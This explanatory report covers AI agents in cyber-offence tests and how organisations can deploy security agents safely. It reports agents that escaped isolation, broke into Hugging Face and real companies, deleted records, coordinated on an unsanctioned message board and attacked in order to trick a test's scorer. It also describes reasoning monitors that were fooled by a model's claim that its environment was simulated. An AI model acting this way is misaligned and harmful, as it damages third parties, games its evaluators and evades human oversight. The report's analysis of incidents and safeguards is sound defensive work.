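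The task was hard, and in some runs a setup error led the agent to believe it couldn't solve it within the intended limits. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood their actions were real.

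### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident was larger and did more damage. In early July, OpenAI was testing several models, including an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym with fewer safeguards than its customers' models have. Unlike AISI, it had tried to keep its agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), another technology company, Modal Labs, also reported access by an OpenAI agent.

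METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. They expected the scorer to check whether they had solved the task properly, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

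Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but hadn't tampered with public models or the software the company distributes. When it published its statement on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and advised users to replace their access tokens too. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

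In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. METR and Redwood didn't assess this estimate because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

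OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and concludes that without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Attackers face the same risk. OpenAI's agents caused an outage of one of its internal services and later gained full control of one of its research clusters. A criminal group running similar agents would probably have weaker defences against them than OpenAI did.

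### Whether clear instructions are enough

Anthropic found four incidents in its cyber tests, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each prompt, Claude was told that it had no internet access but not which systems were in scope. A setup error had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

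Anthropic reran parts of these tests, varying the evidence the models saw. Opus 4.7 continued the attack much less often when it saw clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5's behaviour changed little as the signs of a real target became clearer, and it stopped only when they were unambiguous. A written scope is therefore worth having, but a company can't rely on it alone.

Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real systems because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

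### From test conditions to a company's network

These incidents are weak evidence about ordinary products, mainly because the usual safeguards were off. OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic examined three of its incidents in depth and concluded that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three. A separate safeguard in Claude Code, which screens the agent's actions, would have blocked two.

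The tasks were also unusual. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board. An agent that summarises alerts or reviews code has less reason to look for a way around its limits. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

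However, a company that wants an agent to test its own network does tell the agent to attack it. The company may also set a goal the agent can't reach, because a well-defended network may have no way in. And it may have chosen a model with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5. AISI says the exact configurations it tested aren't commercially available, but a Mythos customer's setup is closer to them than an ordinary Fable user's.

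Setup errors are common outside laboratories too. Agents also stray with less dramatic results, as they did for most of the AI-assisted testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues.

Even safeguards that reduce an agent's errors a hundredfold may leave a risk that matters to a heavy user. Suppose an agent would attack the wrong system in 10 percent of jobs without safeguards and 0.1 percent with them. A company that ran five jobs a day would still have an 84 percent chance of at least one such attack in a year. The true rates for ordinary work may be far lower, but nobody has published good estimates.

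### Precautions and their cost

OpenAI advises customers to run security agents in isolated environments, away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and to test the isolation regularly. It also advises them to specify which systems and actions they authorise, and to enforce those limits through the agent's permissions. It recommends that an automatic reviewer check any action outside the isolated environment before the agent takes it, with human oversight for riskier work.

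The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, is stricter. It says organisations should never give agents broad access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out most penetration testing by agents. After the Hugging Face incident, the Directorate was more encouraging. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026), the Directorate thinks agents could greatly help defenders, who should start with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy as they gain confidence in it.

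Isolating an AI agent takes work. New Zealand's NCSC's *Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that organisations ideally give a flaw-finding AI access only to a testing or development environment. Someone has to build that environment and keep it similar to the live system, as AISI did for its cloud exercise. An agent without internet access also can't download a tool it needs during a job, so staff have to supply it or let the job fail.

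Reviewing actions slows the agent down. If an agent takes 500 actions and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, approval takes more than four hours. If only 5 percent of the actions need approval, it takes less than 13 minutes. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the joint guidance as recommending human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. This saves most of the reviewer's time, but it works only if the company has correctly identified the risky actions beforehand.

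An automatic reviewer is faster, but it can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A company that depends on one AI to supervise another should therefore have the supervising AI check the agent's actions as well as its explanations.

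Someone also has to respond to the alerts. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A week has 168 hours, so constant cover takes more than four people working 40 hours each, although they can do other work between alerts. A small company could instead run agents only while someone is at work, but it would lose the benefit of running them overnight. OpenAI accepted major disruption for its own precautions, including moving staff to safety work, pausing some training and delaying its largest planned training run.

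Companies can't avoid these costs just by testing an agent more thoroughly before using it. In an interview with BCS, the British professional body for computing, the UK intelligence agency GCHQ said that test environments inevitably differ from real operations. It recommended designing systems so that a failure does limited damage.

### Questions to ask before sending code

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published ten questions for organisations that want to use AI to find software flaws. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, they start with the organisation's goal and whether AI is the best way to achieve it. The Centre warns that finding flaws can make security worse without a process for ranking and repairing them.

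It supports this with figures for 2025, when more than 40,000 flaws received CVE identifiers. CISA added about 400 flaws to its list of those that attackers had used, and about 40 of these were unknown to the software's maker when the attacks began. On these figures, attackers used about one recorded flaw in 100, and only about one in 1,000 before its maker knew of it. Most organisations would therefore gain more from installing existing patches and controlling access than from searching for new flaws.

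The guidance also covers the model's permissions, its access to live systems and the isolation around it. It covers how long the provider keeps the organisation's data and, for a hosted model, where the provider keeps it and which country's laws apply. For organisations that go ahead, the Centre recommends starting with systems exposed to the internet and having both AI and people check the results.

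### Retained data and private hosting

In June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' platforms, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). The rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing, and customers couldn't opt out. Anthropic says it uses the data only for safety and not for training, logs all human access to it and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

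Anthropic says it keeps requests to catch new kinds of attack, including abuse spread over many requests, and to reduce mistaken blocks. A provider that deleted each request immediately would struggle to notice a pattern across a week of harmless-looking questions. But a security team's requests may contain private source code and descriptions of unfixed flaws. If a company scans its code every week, the provider holds about four scans' worth of this data at any time. An intruder who reached those records could learn how to attack many customers at once.

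A company may also send such data to a provider without choosing to. Forrester warns that any supplier can add one of these models to its product overnight, so it recommends asking suppliers which models they use and how they handle the data.

Some defenders prefer to host a model privately for these reasons, and because a provider can block urgent work or lose permission to offer a model, as Anthropic did in June. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a capable model they can run on their own infrastructure. This is good advice for an organisation with the hardware and staff, since a break-in is a bad time to install and test a new model. Hugging Face adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

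A company that hosts its own model does not have to trust a provider with its data, but it loses the provider's filters and monitoring. It also has to supply the software and instructions around the model, which were the source of the hundredfold improvement that OpenAI measured. A team that moves to private hosting to protect its code may therefore need to spend more on supervising the agent.

The monitoring that worries defenders also discourages attackers from using commercial services, because it can get them banned and leave evidence for investigators. Attackers' use of stolen keys and pooled accounts suggests they take this risk seriously, though nobody can count how many avoid these services because of it.

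### What security teams report

Surveys from 2026 suggest that security teams use AI widely but seldom let it act alone. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) presents a survey of IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a training company. The report isn't free of commercial interests, since the security vendor Backslash distributes it and Bromiley works for another security company. According to Journal of Accountancy, the share of respondents actively using AI in their security strategy rose from 50 to 78 percent in a year. Two thirds said AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year, and only 27 percent called their deployment mature. One respondent said they treat the AI as a "digital intern" and check its work.

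The share reporting significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats also rose, from 45 to 63 percent. More people were using the tools, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the tools got worse. If the percentages cover all respondents and only users reported problems, the share of users with problems fell from 90 to 81 percent.

Reported adoption also depends on how the question is worded and who answers it. Digitalisation World's *The rise of AI in cybersecurity* reports a 2025 survey of 436 professionals by ISC2, a professional body, in which 30 percent had built AI security tools into their work and 42 percent were testing them. SANS put adoption that year at 50 percent. In Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), 79 percent of security operations centres use AI tools, but only 36 percent have built them into a defined workflow. Without a defined workflow, each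 analyst has to decide when to trust the output.

Vendors have surveyed security professionals more directly about autonomy. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, found that 14 percent of respondents let AI take some remedial actions without a person's involvement, in a survey of more than 1,500 people, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In the same survey, 74 percent said they were limiting AI's autonomy until its output became easier to explain, yet 89 percent said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Better explanations may therefore not be enough to persuade them to allow more autonomy. Understanding an agent's reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will stay within its task.

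Strike48's *The State of Agentic Security 2026* (2026) surveyed 100 security leaders at large and mid-sized organisations and names trust as the main barrier. In the survey, 84 percent agreed that agents should do first-level work, the initial sorting of alerts, and 22 percent were ready to automate basic tasks of this kind. Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the 22 percent were ready to "fully automate" the work. Strike48, which sells security agents, presents the 62-point difference as a gap between belief and deployment. But a leader who wants an agent to sort alerts and a person to approve its decisions could consistently agree that agents should do this work without being ready to automate it.
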